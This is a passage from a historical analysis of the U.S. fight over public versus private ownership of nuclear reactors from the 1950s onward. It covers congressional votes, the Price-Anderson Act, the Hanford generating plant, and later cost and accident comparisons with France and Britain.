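A good number of Republicans must also have been absent or voted with Holifield. Democrats had won 232 of the 435 seats in 1954, and without the 54 absentees and dissenters, about 178 were left to support the bill. If all 203 Republicans had joined the 27 Democrats in voting against it, the bill would have lost by about fifty votes, but the actual margin was smaller. The House was closer to approving federal reactors than the parties' public positions suggested, and the Democrats had enough members to pass the bill if they had agreed among themselves.

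Strauss was jubilant and thought the vote had vindicated the administration.

### The 1956 campaign

Senator Kefauver was already attacking the Republicans over nuclear power. In May, while seeking the Democratic presidential nomination, he charged that the country had "fallen woefully behind" the Soviet Union, Britain and France because Eisenhower insisted that private industry be the only developer. A month later he blamed "Republican Freebooters." At their convention in August, the Democrats accused the AEC of being too slow, secretive and cautious, and said the United States was lagging in a race for power, prestige and world markets.

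Kefauver's charge was wrong on one point, since the AEC owned the Shippingport reactor and had offered to own others in its second round. The Democrats' complaint that the program was slow was better founded. They wanted more nuclear power sooner, and Holl and colleagues point out that they did not attack it as reckless or dangerous.

In private, though, Anderson was also quarreling with the AEC about safety. A small experimental breeder in Idaho had suffered a core meltdown, and the AEC's safety advisers wanted more study of the accident before Detroit Edison's group went ahead with its much larger private breeder in Michigan. The AEC feared that a delay would hurt the demonstration program, and it would not release the advisers' report, even to the state. Anderson told Michigan's governor about the report. Touran records that Anderson was angry enough to suggest that the next Congress consider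 separating the AEC's licensing work from its research and production. Almost two years earlier, he had also objected to learning of a reactor agreement from a press announcement.

Eisenhower won the election easily, but the Democrats kept both houses of Congress. According to Touran, this was the first presidential campaign in which nuclear issues were prominent, and the public had less confidence in the AEC afterward.

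Although Gore had lost the vote on his bill, the AEC accepted a good part of his argument. It approved two more projects for public power bodies: an organic-cooled reactor at Piqua, Ohio, and the Consumers Public Power District's sodium-graphite reactor, to be built at Hallam, Nebraska. This was partly a response to rural cooperatives, who said the AEC favored the big private utilities. Strauss worried that once the AEC began such spending, it would be unable to stop. But the commissioners agreed that winning the international race in reactor development mattered more than keeping the government out.

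### What the Democrats gained in 1957

Anderson had leverage over the private side in the new Congress. The companies that made nuclear equipment were demanding protection from the cost of a serious accident, which could exceed any insurance they could buy. Only Congress could provide that protection, and a bill to do so would have to go through the Joint Committee. In March 1957 Anderson warned Strauss that the committee would hold the bill back until the administration cooperated more on nuclear power legislation.

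Unexpected help then came from Clarence Cannon, the Missouri Democrat who chaired the House Appropriations Committee. He declared the demonstration program illegal because Congress had not specifically authorized any of its projects. Holl and colleagues say that Cannon was technically wrong. The AEC had paid for the projects from its operating budget, and the 1954 Act did not require Congress to authorize that spending project by project. Cannon still demanded that Congress amend the Act to give itself oversight.

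Anderson suggested the milder solution of leaving the law as it was if the AEC let the Joint Committee authorize the projects. The AEC disliked the idea but agreed. Until then, the AEC could choose a company, negotiate the terms and inform the committee. After 1957, the committee could reject a project, change its terms or add one of its own when it wrote the AEC's yearly authorization bill. The 1957 bill, H.R. 8996, covered the AEC's construction projects and its research assistance for atomic power plants, and the House passed it with the president's support, according to Voteview.

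The committee's new authority did not give it a majority for federal reactors. Voteview's *85th Congress > House > Vote 88* records that on August 21, 1957, the House voted 214 to 135 for an amendment by Cole that provided $30 million for a third round of cooperation with industry. The amendment had the president's support and passed in a House with a Democratic majority. The House had narrowly rejected a $440 million program of government plants a year earlier, but it was willing to spend this much smaller sum to help others build plants.

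Soon after the AEC gave way on authorizations, Anderson and Representative Price introduced the accident bill, and Congress passed it quickly. Eisenhower signed the Price-Anderson Act on September 2, 1957. It had three main terms:

- Reactor operators had to carry as much insurance as private companies would sell them.
- The government would cover up to $500 million of damage above that amount, for the operators and their suppliers.
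- Total liability for an accident could not exceed the private and federal coverage combined.

In 1953 the administration had planned to make owners responsible for the financial risks of their reactors, as in other industries. Under the new law, the government took on much of the risk of a severe accident, and victims could not recover damages above the limit from the owner. The act made it easier for companies to own reactors, though it was named after two Democrats who had wanted the AEC to build them. In return, their committee had gained a say over each reactor project the AEC wanted to support.

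Relations between the AEC and the committee improved after July 1958, when John McCone, an engineer, succeeded Strauss as chairman. He worked closely with Anderson and Holifield, but he scrutinized every reactor project and refused to go ahead with any he considered unsound. The Joint Committee drafted a program of 21 reactors of various types, to be built over five to seven years. The committee thought the country could demonstrate economic nuclear power by 1970 if the AEC gave firm direction. The AEC spent more than a year on its own review and in February 1960 published a ten-year plan to make nuclear power competitive in regions with expensive fuel. The two bodies now roughly agreed on the timetable, but both had to work within Eisenhower's budgets, and the AEC's plan did not include large federal power plants.

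### Electricity from a plutonium reactor at Hanford

The public side's best remaining chance was at Hanford, Washington, where the AEC made plutonium. The wartime reactors there ran too cool to generate power efficiently, and their heat went into the Columbia River. In 1958 the Joint Committee used its authority over the AEC's projects to add a new production reactor that the administration had not requested. Senator Henry Jackson of Washington, a Democrat on the committee, wanted one that could also produce electricity. Congress approved a design that ran hot enough to make steam but did not pay for turbines and generators. Without them, the new reactor's heat would also go into the river.

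President Kennedy, a Democrat who took office in January 1961, asked Congress for $95 million to add a generating plant at Hanford. Anderson and Holifield had expected a vigorous civilian reactor program from him, but Holl and colleagues report that he put a crash space program first and that federal spending on demonstration reactors continued to fall. The Hanford proposal, however, called for the government to generate electricity on a large scale.

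The economics looked unusually good. The plant would produce about 800,000 kilowatts, so its turbines and generators would cost about $120 per kilowatt, compared with about $165 for the proposed Dixon-Yates coal plant. The steam would cost little extra as long as the AEC ran the reactor for plutonium, and the electricity would be very cheap if the government counted the reactor as a military expense.

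That accounting was also the main weakness of the plan as evidence for public power. The price of the electricity depended on a decision about how much of the reactor's cost to charge to it and how much to plutonium. The British had the same problem with their reactors. Cheap electricity from Hanford would have shown only that the government could get some value from heat it would otherwise have thrown away. It would not have shown that a government could build an economical power reactor, and it could not have served as a yardstick for a private utility, which had no weapons program to pay for its steam. If the AEC ever stopped needing the plutonium, the plant's owner would have to pay the reactor's full running costs or find another source of steam.

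The Senate and the House divided again in 1961. On July 18, Senator Hickenlooper moved to strike the $95 million, and the Senate rejected his amendment by 54 votes to 36, as Voteview's *Key Vote 87th Congress > Senate > Vote 97* shows. On August 8, the House voted 235 to 164 to instruct its negotiators to reject the generating plant, according to Voteview's *Key Vote 87th Congress > House > Vote 70*. James Van Zandt, a Republican from Pennsylvania, a leading coal state, made the motion. The House prevailed that year, and the AEC continued building the reactor without turbines.

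In 1956 the House came within twelve votes of keeping the Gore-Holifield bill alive. It later rejected the Hanford plant by 71 votes, although the plant would have cost less than a quarter as much and the president supported it. Part of the reason may be that Gore and Holifield had offered reactors to several regions, while Hanford's power would go to the Northwest, which already had cheap electricity from federal dams. A representative from another region could see the plant as a subsidy that would help the Northwest attract factories from his own district.

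The Washington Public Power Supply System, formed by the state's public utility districts in 1957, found a way around the House's objection. It offered to build the generating plant with money from its own bonds, buy the steam from the AEC, and offer private utilities half of the electricity. Congress accepted this arrangement in 1962, and the plant began operating in 1966.

As at Shippingport, the AEC owned the reactor and another organization built and owned the turbines and generators, but at Hanford that organization was a public body instead of a private utility. The districts got a large new supply of power without a federal appropriation for the generating plant, and private utilities in the region got a share of electricity that they could not produce themselves.

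## Why private ownership won

The private side's victory was limited. Cities, states, power districts and every federal agency except the AEC kept the right to own licensed reactors, and several of them later did. Los Angeles's city power department sponsored one of three projects in a round of large reactors that the AEC opened in 1962. In May 1965, the managing director of the Washington Public Power Supply System, which built the Hanford generating plant, announced that nuclear power was the Pacific Northwest's resource of the future, according to the Northwest Power and Conservation Council. Marks had correctly judged in 1955 that public power groups were strong enough to hold their position even under an unfriendly administration.

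Reactors did not enlarge public power's share of the market the way federal dams had. Congress made such growth unlikely in 1954, when it let private companies own reactors, and the House did so again in 1956 and 1961, when it turned down large federal power plants. Some of the usual explanations fit only one of these decisions.

### The companies' head start

Company engineers began studying the AEC's reactor work in 1951, more than two years before any public agency did. If this head start decided who would own reactors, we would expect companies to have had great influence on the 1954 law and public agencies to have been slow to propose their own reactors.

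Companies influenced the law but did not get everything they asked for. Mazuzan and Walker count more than fifty witnesses, from forty-six companies, organizations and government agencies, at the Joint Committee's 1953 hearings, and George Norris Jr., the committee lawyer who helped draft the 1954 bill, had long experience in industry. Industry witnesses generally wanted companies to own nuclear fuel as well as reactors, but the committee refused because it thought Congress would never let private owners hold enough material to make weapons.

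Public agencies, however, were quick to propose reactors. By Touran's figures, the four reactors that sponsors offered to build in the spring of 1955 totaled 455,000 kilowatts. The Nebraska public power district's reactor accounted for 75,000 of these, or 16 percent, a little less than public power's share of the country's generating capacity. One proposal is a very small sample, but it shows that a public agency could enter the field soon after joining the studies, and the Nebraska district's trouble was money.

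Official preference also contributed to the head start. Mazuzan and Walker write that key AEC officials already believed in the Truman years that private industry could best develop power reactors. In 1946 Westinghouse, Allis-Chalmers and General Electric sent engineers to Oak Ridge to work on a power reactor, but the AEC canceled the project the next year. The 1951 studies gave utilities some of the access that manufacturers already had. Manufacturers were also willing to sell reactors to cities, so their knowledge did not by itself favor private owners.

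### The turn against federal power

Eisenhower took office determined to reverse twenty years of federal policy toward electric utilities (Wells, *Public Power in the Eisenhower Administration*, 2008). If the president's party decided who would own reactors, atomic policy should have changed in 1953 and changed back in 1961, when a Democrat returned to the White House.

Federal policy on atomic power changed in 1953. The AEC staff's early drafts of that year's policy statement had the government developing atomic power with private assistance. Mazuzan and Walker report that Eisenhower's advisers wanted private companies to take more of the lead, with government assistance, and that the published statement was a compromise. Eisenhower also chose Strauss to run the AEC. According to Power Magazine, Strauss was a conservative Republican whom Hickenlooper had suggested for the job.

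The policy did not change back under Kennedy. In a November 1962 study, the AEC advised him that reactors cooled with ordinary water were close to competitive and needed only moderate government help to win wide acceptance among utilities. It also conceded that the programs of the 1950s had produced an "over-capitalized and underused" nuclear industry. Holl and colleagues report that Kennedy had asked for the study without committing to any particular nuclear program, and that his science adviser was skeptical of it. Kennedy asked for the Hanford generating plant, but the House turned him down.

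Congress therefore mattered more than the president's party, and it had begun to turn against federal power while Truman was still president. In 1952 it refused to fund the TVA's Fulton plant. Marks also cites Roanoke Rapids, a dam site in North Carolina. Because Congress did not act, the Federal Power Commission could license a private company to develop the site, over the strong objections of Truman's interior secretary.

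A House majority drawn from both parties is the best single explanation for the votes against federal plants. It explains the 1954 Act less well, because even Holifield and Price, who wanted a strong federal program, agreed in committee that companies should be allowed to own reactors.

The administration accepted public reactors in other countries, where they would not take customers from American utilities. Abroad, it gave its strongest support to Euratom, through which six European governments planned to finance and coordinate nuclear research. Strauss was uneasy about what he saw as Euratom's socialistic side, but Holl and colleagues find that the American dispute over public power did not seriously endanger the policy.

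### The vote on Hells Canyon

A vote on a dam lets us compare senators' attitudes toward atomic energy with their attitudes toward public power. On July 19, 1956, five days before the House debated the Gore-Holifield bill, the Senate rejected a federal dam at Hells Canyon by 51 votes to 41 (Voteview, *84th Congress > Senate > Vote 200*).

Hells Canyon is a gorge on the Snake River, mostly between Idaho and Oregon. Intermountain Histories' *Hells Canyon Dam* explains that the Idaho Power Company asked in 1947 for a license to build three dams there, while supporters of public power wanted a single high dam. Fascinating Politics' *Hells Canyon Dam* (2025) describes Eisenhower's alternative to federal construction as a partnership in which private companies would build and own hydroelectric dams. His administration withdrew the federal project, and the Federal Power Commission approved the company's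 dams in August 1955. So the Senate was voting on whether to override a license that a private utility already held.

The Senate passed the federal reactor bill in the same month that it rejected the dam, by nine votes as Anderson remembered it, so senators were not simply voting for or against public power. On the dam, 41 senators voted in favor and four did not vote. If about ninety senators voted on the reactor bill, a margin of nine means that about fifty supported it, and at least four or five of them must have voted against the dam.

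The reactor and dam bills differed in more than the use of atomic energy. The sponsors had softened the reactor bill so that the plants would supply the AEC's own sites. Companies could also still have built their own reactors alongside the six federal ones, whereas the high dam would have taken the stretch of river that Idaho Power had a license to develop.

The dam also had local opponents. Idaho Power warned farmers that they might lose their irrigation water rights to a federal project, according to a BC Studies review of Karl Brooks's history of the dispute. Western farmers had no such worry about reactors. These differences could explain why a few senators switched sides.

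The reactor bill probably did not fail because members of Congress disliked atomic power, since federal reactors did better in the Senate than a federal dam did. The Senate first rejected the dam, then approved it in June 1957. The dam bill died in the House, where the Gore-Holifield reactor bill had also failed. In the mid-1950s, large federal power projects of both kinds faced more difficulty in the House than in the Senate.

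The Hells Canyon fight was also as much about money as principle. An interviewee in the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Water Resources People and Issues* called it a fight between public and private power, but recalled that some Idaho businessmen and irrigators supported the federal dam to get better rates from Idaho Power. The interviewee also said that the company had once backed the dam, but withdrew its support after officials changed how they would price the electricity.

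### Coal interests and cheap coal

Anderson blamed the reactor bill's defeat in the House partly on the coal industry, though he listed the private power companies ahead of it. If he was right about coal, Democrats from coal districts should make up a large share of the 27 who voted with the Republicans and the 27 who did not vote. The totals alone cannot confirm this, because members could have had many reasons to defect or stay away.

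Six switched votes would have saved the bill, so the coal industry could easily have decided the outcome. So could any other group that swayed six members, such as the private utilities. The party leaders' failure to bring 27 Democrats to the floor could also have decided it.

The House's votes look more like opposition to federal ownership than protection of coal. Private reactors threatened coal too, but Congress opened the field to them in 1954, and in 1957 the House, having turned down federal plants, voted by a wide margin to spend money helping other owners build reactors. The coal industry may not have thought the 1957 program large enough to fight. The Hanford plant lost by 71 votes in 1961, a margin also too large to attribute to the coal districts without evidence of how their members voted.

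The low price of coal probably mattered more than the coal lobby. In 1952 a presidential commission under William Paley suggested that fossil fuel shortages might become serious as early as 1975. That was soon enough to justify research but not a crash program. Mazuzan and Walker conclude that the country's need for nuclear electricity seemed at least a generation away.

Cheap coal should have slowed every kind of owner, since a city had no more reason than a company to pay extra for nuclear power. It therefore explains the slow pace of construction better than it explains who owned the plants. But it did help the private side by weakening the case for federal construction. If the country had been short of electricity, companies' reluctance to pay for reactors would have been a strong argument for the government to build them. Since coal was plentiful, Congress could leave the matter to companies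 and wait.

Britain, which needed a new fuel more urgently than the United States did, built its first large reactors through the state. But the British government had nationalized the electricity industry in the 1940s, so it is hard to tell whether Britain chose state ownership of reactors because it was short of fuel or because the state already owned the industry. In both countries, reactors went mainly to whoever already supplied most of the electricity.

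### What the 1954 Act made easy

A private company needed only a license to build a reactor, but the AEC needed a new law and an appropriation to build a commercial one. Mazuzan and Walker note that the drafters took the licensing provisions almost word for word from the Federal Communications Act of 1934, under which the government licensed mostly private radio stations. That model suited an industry of many private owners under federal supervision.

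The law's starting point may have helped private ownership win. A federal plant needed the approval of both chambers of Congress, while private projects went ahead without a vote. In 1956 and again in 1961, the Senate favored a federal plant and the House did not, so nothing passed and private ownership remained the rule. If the law had instead required an act of Congress for each private reactor, the same disagreement might have stopped the companies.

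The TVA's later history also supports this explanation. In 1959 Congress allowed it to pay for new power plants by selling its own bonds, and it later bought large reactors. Once this federal agency no longer needed an appropriation for each plant, it could own reactors under the 1954 Act.

But Congress chose these rules, and a later majority could have changed them. The rules also do not explain why city power systems, which could build without an act of Congress, did not build more of the early reactors. Most of these systems were too small to use a full-size reactor and had no reserves to spend on research.

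The existing ownership of the industry had a larger effect. Private utilities owned most of the country's generating capacity and had the customers and lines that a large plant needed, so they were always likely to build most of the reactors under a law that let everyone apply on nearly equal terms. The public side needed a rule that strongly favored it, like the one that gave public buyers preference for power from federal dams. The 1954 Act gave public buyers a similar preference for electricity from the AEC's own reactors, but the AEC had little to sell. The Act's licensing preference covered only commercial licenses, which nobody yet needed.

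### Federal aid

Private ownership might still have failed if companies had refused to build. According to Mazuzan and Walker, industry made clear at the 1953 hearings that it was unwilling to bear the full cost of development. Alfred Iddles, president of Babcock & Wilcox, a maker of boilers and other heavy equipment, testified that private enterprise would take part only if the terms attracted investors.

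The government improved the terms for private owners with the demonstration program, which offered seven-year loans of fuel, and with the Price-Anderson Act. Holifield had opposed an earlier version of the act in 1956 as an uneconomic subsidy. The Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study* (2017) concludes that the federal government was instrumental in making commercial nuclear power possible and that its policies gave utilities incentives to invest.

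The first demonstration round is only weak evidence that companies would have built reactors without government aid. Two of the three private groups asked for little except insurance, but insurance covered the one loss that could have bankrupted a utility. Both groups also relied on government research and government-owned fuel.

Federal aid better explains how private ownership survived than why Congress preferred it. The AEC also helped public owners, and a public agency with no money for research often needed that help more. Congress could have spent the same money on more reactors like the one in Nebraska. Without aid to the companies, Congress would have had to wait for them to build reactors on their own or get an early start by building the plants itself.

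### How historians explain the outcome

Mazuzan and Walker, who wrote their history for the government's nuclear safety regulator, attribute the 1954 Act to a combination of developments. Engineers knew how to build atomic power plants, and experts expected the country to need new sources of energy eventually. Companies were interested if they could get information and government assistance, and officials wanted to protect American prestige abroad. Mazuzan and Walker treat the rivalry between public and private power mostly as an obstacle the bill had to overcome.

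Wells instead treats the reactors as part of the history of electricity. Eisenhower wanted to restrict public power in general, and he tried to do so with the Dixon-Yates contract, the western dams and the atomic program. Brooks similarly sees the 1952 election as a referendum on the New Deal, and he credits Idaho Power with winning an argument about the proper size of government.

Hewlett and Holl, in a passage that Atomic Insights reprints, attribute the 1956 defeat in Congress to Cole's success with amendments and to divisions among Democrats. They also stress the administration's refusal to accept any substantial increase in spending on nuclear power. On their account, the budget was an obstacle to a larger program regardless of who would own the plants.

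Historians also differ over how eager the companies were. Mazuzan and Walker treat the companies' interest as real but conditional. Brian Balogh, in *Chain Reaction* (1991), gives more weight to experts and administrators inside the government, who promoted nuclear power before utilities had much demand for it. Much of the evidence fits both views, because a utility could want the right to own reactors, if only to keep the government from owning them, and still be in no hurry to pay for one.

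Mazuzan and Walker's explanation works best for 1954, when even supporters of public power accepted private reactors. Wells's works better for 1956 and 1961, when private ownership was already legal and Congress was voting on whether the federal government should also own large plants.

### If six Democrats had voted the other way

If six of the Democrats who voted to send the Gore-Holifield bill back to committee had instead voted to keep it, and the House had then passed it, the two chambers would have had three days before adjournment to agree on a final text.

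Eisenhower could then have stopped the bill by leaving it unsigned. When Congress has adjourned, a bill that the president does not sign within ten days, not counting Sundays, does not become law, and Congress cannot override him. Even with Congress in session, an override would have needed 64 votes in a full Senate, and a margin of nine means that at most 52 senators had supported the bill.

Eisenhower might not have vetoed the bill. Cole's amendments had made it more acceptable to the administration, and a veto in an election year would have helped Democrats argue that he was letting the Soviet Union get ahead in a field he had promised to lead.

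Even if Eisenhower had signed the bill, Congress would have had to give the AEC the $440 million over several years, so the House would have had several more chances to delay or cut the program. But members seldom like to abandon a half-built plant, especially one in their own district. Strauss, who opposed the program, would have run it for almost two years.

The six reactors would have mattered a great deal to the early nuclear industry. Their 880,000 kilowatts would have been most of the country's nuclear capacity in 1965 if the low end of the forecast Marks cited, 1 million kilowatts, had proved right. State regulators could have compared public plants with private ones, and federal engineers would have gained experience with several designs.

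The six proposed federal plants would have had little effect on who owned the electricity supply. Forecasters expected the country to have about 200 million kilowatts of generating capacity in 1965, and the six plants would have supplied less than half of 1 percent of it. Private companies would have kept their licenses and their customers. The government would have become the main owner of reactors only if Congress had approved many more federal plants in later years, and in 1961 a Democratic House rejected even the one at Hanford.

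## What later reactors show about speed, public money, cost and safety

Private utilities, cities, cooperatives, federal agencies and foreign governments have all owned reactors since the 1950s, so each side's predictions can now be compared with what happened. The comparison is rough, because public and private owners built at different times, with different designs and sometimes for different purposes.

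### The first power reactors

The first large power reactors belonged to governments.

| Reactor | Owner | Construction began | First supplied the grid | Approximate initial size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calder Hall, first unit | British Atomic Energy Authority | August 1953 | August 1956 | 50,000 kilowatts |
| Shippingport | AEC | September 1954 | December 1957 | 60,000 kilowatts |
| Dresden | Commonwealth Edison | 1956 | April 1960 | 180,000 kilowatts |
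| Yankee | Yankee Atomic Electric | late 1957 | November 1960 | 110,000 kilowatts |

Both government plants, Calder Hall and Shippingport, were running more than two years before either private one, Dresden or Yankee, mainly because their builders started earlier. Calder Hall and Yankee each took about three years to build, Shippingport slightly longer, and Dresden almost four. When the British began Calder Hall, American law still barred private companies from owning reactors.

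Public ownership still had the advantage of an early start. A government could begin a plant that nobody expected to pay for itself, while a utility first had to find partners, agree on terms with the AEC and satisfy its investors.

Calder Hall is a poor guide to how fast a government could build a civilian plant, because its main purpose was to make plutonium for British bombs. Berkeley and Bradwell, the first British stations meant mainly for electricity, were also state-owned. Work on them began in 1957, and they started supplying power in 1962, two years after Dresden. In the United States, according to the Department of Energy, General Electric and Pacific Gas and Electric started up a small boiling-water reactor in Pleasanton, California, in 1957, the same year as Shippingport.

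Britain led in the 1950s but exported only two reactors, to Italy and Japan. Most countries that built reactors later, including France, West Germany and Japan, relied on American water-cooled designs. The delay that worried Gore in 1956 did little lasting harm to American exports.

### How the demonstration plants turned out

The AEC's demonstration program produced thirteen plants. Private utilities sponsored nine, and public agencies or cooperatives sponsored four: Hallam in Nebraska, Piqua in Ohio, Elk River in Minnesota and La Crosse in Wisconsin. The AEC owned the reactors at all four, although the Nebraska district had originally offered to own the one at Hallam.

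Both public and private plants had failures. Sodium-cooled Hallam and Piqua, which used an organic coolant, closed within a few years. Among the private plants, neither Detroit Edison's Fermi breeder nor South Dakota's Pathfinder, which tried to superheat steam inside the reactor, entered commercial operation. Simpler water-cooled plants did better under both kinds of owner. La Crosse ran until 1987 and Yankee until 1991.

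A plant's design was therefore a better guide to its fate than its ownership. This gives some support to the technical case against the Gore-Holifield bill. But private sponsors also chose bad designs, contrary to what advocates of private initiative might have hoped. Detroit Edison's group, for example, chose the breeder even though its own money was at stake.

### How private the private program was

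Energetics, which prepared the Department of Energy study, estimated that the AEC spent $12.7 billion (in 2010 dollars) on civilian power reactor research from 1954 to 1972. The estimate leaves out military research, although the pressurized-water reactor, the most common type in the world, came from the Navy's program. It also leaves out the uranium enrichment plants that the government had built for weapons and later used to make fuel for utilities.

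The Price-Anderson Act's protection from accident claims is much harder to value. Economists have estimated what private insurance against severe accidents would have cost, based on how often such accidents might happen and how much damage they would do. Energetics compared three such estimates, all in 2010 dollars.

| Estimate | Value per reactor per year | Cumulative value |
|---|---|---|
| Dubin and Rothwell, 1990 | $122 million through 1988, then $45 million | $233 billion, 1959–1990 |
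| Heyes and Liston-Heyes, 1998 | $26 million through 1988, then $4.7 million | about $14 billion through 2005 |
| Goldberg, 2000 | not given | $39.7 billion, 1959–1999 |

The largest total is more than sixteen times the smallest. Too few severe accidents have occurred to show which total is most accurate. Heyes and Liston-Heyes reached their much lower figure by reworking Dubin and Rothwell's calculation. Taxpayers did not pay out any of these sums. Private insurers covered the claims after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, and since 1975 Congress has required reactor owners to share the cost of a large accident among themselves.

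The protection mattered anyway, because manufacturers would not sell reactors without it. Charles Weaver, a Westinghouse vice president, told Congress that the company could not risk its financial stability for a relatively small project, however important to the country.

Utilities and their customers still paid for most of the industry. American reactors have a combined capacity of about 100 million kilowatts. At $2,000 per kilowatt in 2010 dollars, a low figure for the group as a whole, they cost at least $200 billion to build. Federal spending on civilian research equaled at most about 6 percent of that. The public share was largest at the start, when the risk was greatest. Dresden benefited from both public and private money. Its sponsors withdrew their application for AEC aid during contract negotiations and financed the plant privately, but it used the same basic design as the experimental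 boiling-water reactors the AEC had been running since 1953.

By 1962 the AEC was offering no more than 10 percent of a large plant's cost, in the form of research before construction. In 1963 General Electric began selling complete plants at a fixed price under turnkey contracts, and Westinghouse soon did the same. The two manufacturers built about fourteen plants on these terms and lost heavily. This was the private risk-taking Eisenhower had hoped for, although manufacturers took the risk instead of utilities.

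The low fixed prices also misled buyers. In the eighteen months after the manufacturers stopped offering fixed-price contracts, utilities ordered another 44 plants and had to cover any overruns themselves. By the time the first full-size commercial plants were running, utilities had ordered 70 million kilowatts of reactors without knowing what one cost to build or operate. In the 1960s private companies moved too fast to learn from their own plants, although supporters of public power had expected them to move too slowly.

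Published accounts from a few federal yardstick reactors might have helped here. But Shippingport's high cost was already public, and buyers assumed larger plants would be much cheaper.

### State programs in France and Britain

France is the usual example of successful public ownership. Électricité de France (EDF), the state utility, adopted an American pressurized-water design, and after the oil shock of 1973 the government approved a rapid expansion. EDF built 58 of these reactors, in three main sizes, and directed the engineering itself. The reactors came to supply about three-quarters of the country's electricity.

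Even so, French reactors became more expensive. In *The Costs of the French Nuclear Scale-up*, Arnulf Grubler (2010) worked out their costs from EDF's yearly investment, because the company had not published figures for individual plants. He found that the inflation-adjusted cost per kilowatt roughly tripled between the first reactors and the last. He called this "negative learning," since experience usually makes a technology cheaper.

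In 2012 France's public auditor, the Cour des comptes, obtained EDF's own figures, which showed that costs had risen, but by less than Grubler had estimated. In 2010 euros, the cost rose from about €1,070 per kilowatt at Fessenheim, the first plant, to €2,060 at Chooz, one of the last. The average for all 58 reactors was about €1,250, or roughly $1,700.

*Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) compares 349 reactors in seven countries. It uses overnight cost, which excludes interest, as if each plant were built in one night. American reactors begun in the late 1960s and finished before the Three Mile Island accident cost between about $600 and $2,500 per kilowatt in 2010 dollars. Most of those finished after the accident cost $3,000 to $6,000, and the most expensive cost about $11,000.

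The early private plants in the United States therefore cost about as much as the French ones, while the later plants cost two or three times as much. The same kind of company owned the American plants throughout, so private ownership alone cannot explain the increase. Lovering and her colleagues also found fairly stable costs in Japan, where private utilities owned the reactors, and falling costs in South Korea, where a state-controlled utility did.

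Jonathan Koomey, Nathan Hultman and Grubler objected in a 2017 reply that overnight cost hides the expense of long delays. They also thought that including early experimental and demonstration reactors made the American trend misleading. Lovering and her colleagues answered that leaving out interest allows comparisons between countries and periods with different interest rates. Both points are reasonable, but leaving out interest matters a great deal when comparing public and private owners, because cheap credit was one of the main advantages claimed for public power.

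Suppose a reactor's owner spends money evenly during construction. At 8 percent interest, financing adds about 28 percent to the pre-interest cost if construction takes six years and about 68 percent if it takes twelve. A public owner that borrows at 4 percent could take twelve years and still add only about 28 percent. Cheap credit can thus offset the extra interest from slow construction, just as it could obscure a plant's high cost in the earlier example of capital charges.

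France's main advantage over the United States was probably standardization. EDF could repeat a design and keep the same engineers. In the United States, about half the utilities that bought reactors bought only one, according to the Department of Energy, and only a tenth managed their own construction or engineering. In *Nuclear Reactors' Construction Costs* (2015), a statistical comparison of French and American plants, Michel Berthélemy and Lina Escobar Rangel found that experience lowered costs only when the same engineering firm built the same model again. Building fewer designs at once also reduced costs by shortening construction.

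State ownership made it easier for France to standardize, because one national utility placed all the orders, but it did not guarantee standardization elsewhere. In the 1960s Britain's state utilities ordered five stations with second-generation, advanced gas-cooled reactors from three industrial groups, each with its own version of the design. Construction of the first station, Dungeness B, began in 1965, and it did not supply electricity until 1983. In *Two British Errors*, the economist David Henderson (1977) ranked the program with the Concorde airliner among the government's most expensive mistakes. When the government tried to sell its nuclear plants with the rest of the electricity industry in 1989, it had to withdraw them because investors would not accept their costs.

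France also lost its advantage when it stopped building regularly. EDF began building a new type of reactor at Flamanville in 2007, expecting it to take about five years and cost €3.3 billion. It first supplied the grid in December 2024, and by then its construction cost had roughly quadrupled.

### Public and private overruns in the United States

In the United States, public and private owners bought similar reactors in the same years and faced the same federal regulator. Comparing them is fairer than comparing countries, though there were far fewer public owners.

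The TVA had the largest public program. It planned seventeen reactors at seven sites because it expected demand for electricity to keep growing quickly. It canceled eight of them between 1982 and 1984 and stopped work on two more in 1988, so only seven ever ran. The first reactor at Watts Bar, Tennessee, took from 1973 to 1996 to finish. The second did not begin commercial operation until 2016, after the TVA had left it unfinished for decades.

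Private utilities made the same mistake about demand. Growth in electricity use fell from an average of 7.4 percent a year before the 1973 oil embargo to 2.9 percent in the last quarter of the century. American utilities had ordered more than 222 million kilowatts of reactors by 1975 but completed only about 100 million and abandoned more than half. The TVA, a federal agency, forecast demand no better than the private companies did and abandoned ten of its seventeen reactors, or 59 percent.

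The Washington Public Power Supply System did worse, finishing only one of the five large reactors it began in the 1970s. It had succeeded with the generating plant at Hanford but had never built a reactor, and it ordered the five from three manufacturers. Their estimated total cost rose from about $4 billion to $24 billion. In January 1982 it canceled two of them, which 88 local utilities had promised to pay for whether or not the plants ever ran. The state's supreme court ruled in 1983 that the Washington utilities among them had lacked the legal power to make that promise. The Supply System then defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds, at the time the largest municipal default in American history.

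Private companies had comparable financial disasters. When the Long Island Lighting Company announced its Shoreham plant in the 1960s, it expected to spend less than $100 million. The plant ended up costing more than $5 billion and never ran commercially. Public Service Company of New Hampshire, the lead owner of the Seabrook plant, went bankrupt in 1988, the first major American utility to do so since the Depression.

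The more useful difference between public and private reactors is who bore the losses. State regulators judged several billion dollars of private utilities' nuclear spending imprudent and refused to let the utilities charge customers for it, so shareholders took those losses. The TVA has no shareholders, so it had to recover the cost of its abandoned plants from its customers over many years. In Washington, bondholders bore much of the loss on the two canceled reactors in the default, while the region's electricity customers paid for two more that the Supply System never finished. Cheap public credit left the risk of a failed reactor in place and shifted it to people who often did not know they carried it.

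Recent reactor projects with both public and private owners have been abandoned or finished late and over budget. South Carolina Electric & Gas, a private utility, owned 55 percent of two reactors at the V.C. Summer plant, and Santee Cooper, a state agency, owned the rest. They abandoned the project in 2017 after spending about $9 billion. The two new reactors at Vogtle, in Georgia, began operating in 2023 and 2024, seven years late and at more than twice the original cost estimate. Georgia Power, a private utility, managed the project but owned less than half of it, and cooperatives and municipal systems owned the rest.

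### Accidents and shutdowns

On March 22, 1975, workers at the TVA's Browns Ferry plant in Alabama were using a candle to look for air leaks around electrical cables when the flame set fire to the foam that sealed the gaps. The fire burned for about seven hours, damaged some 1,600 cables and disabled the emergency cooling systems on one reactor. Operators kept the fuel covered by improvising with other pumps, and no significant radiation escaped. The accident showed that a single fire could knock out safety systems that engineers had treated as independent.

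Four years later, a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, a private plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped. Operators misread their instruments and reduced the flow of emergency water, and about half the reactor's core melted. President Carter's commission on the accident criticized the operators' training, the utility, the manufacturer and the federal regulator.

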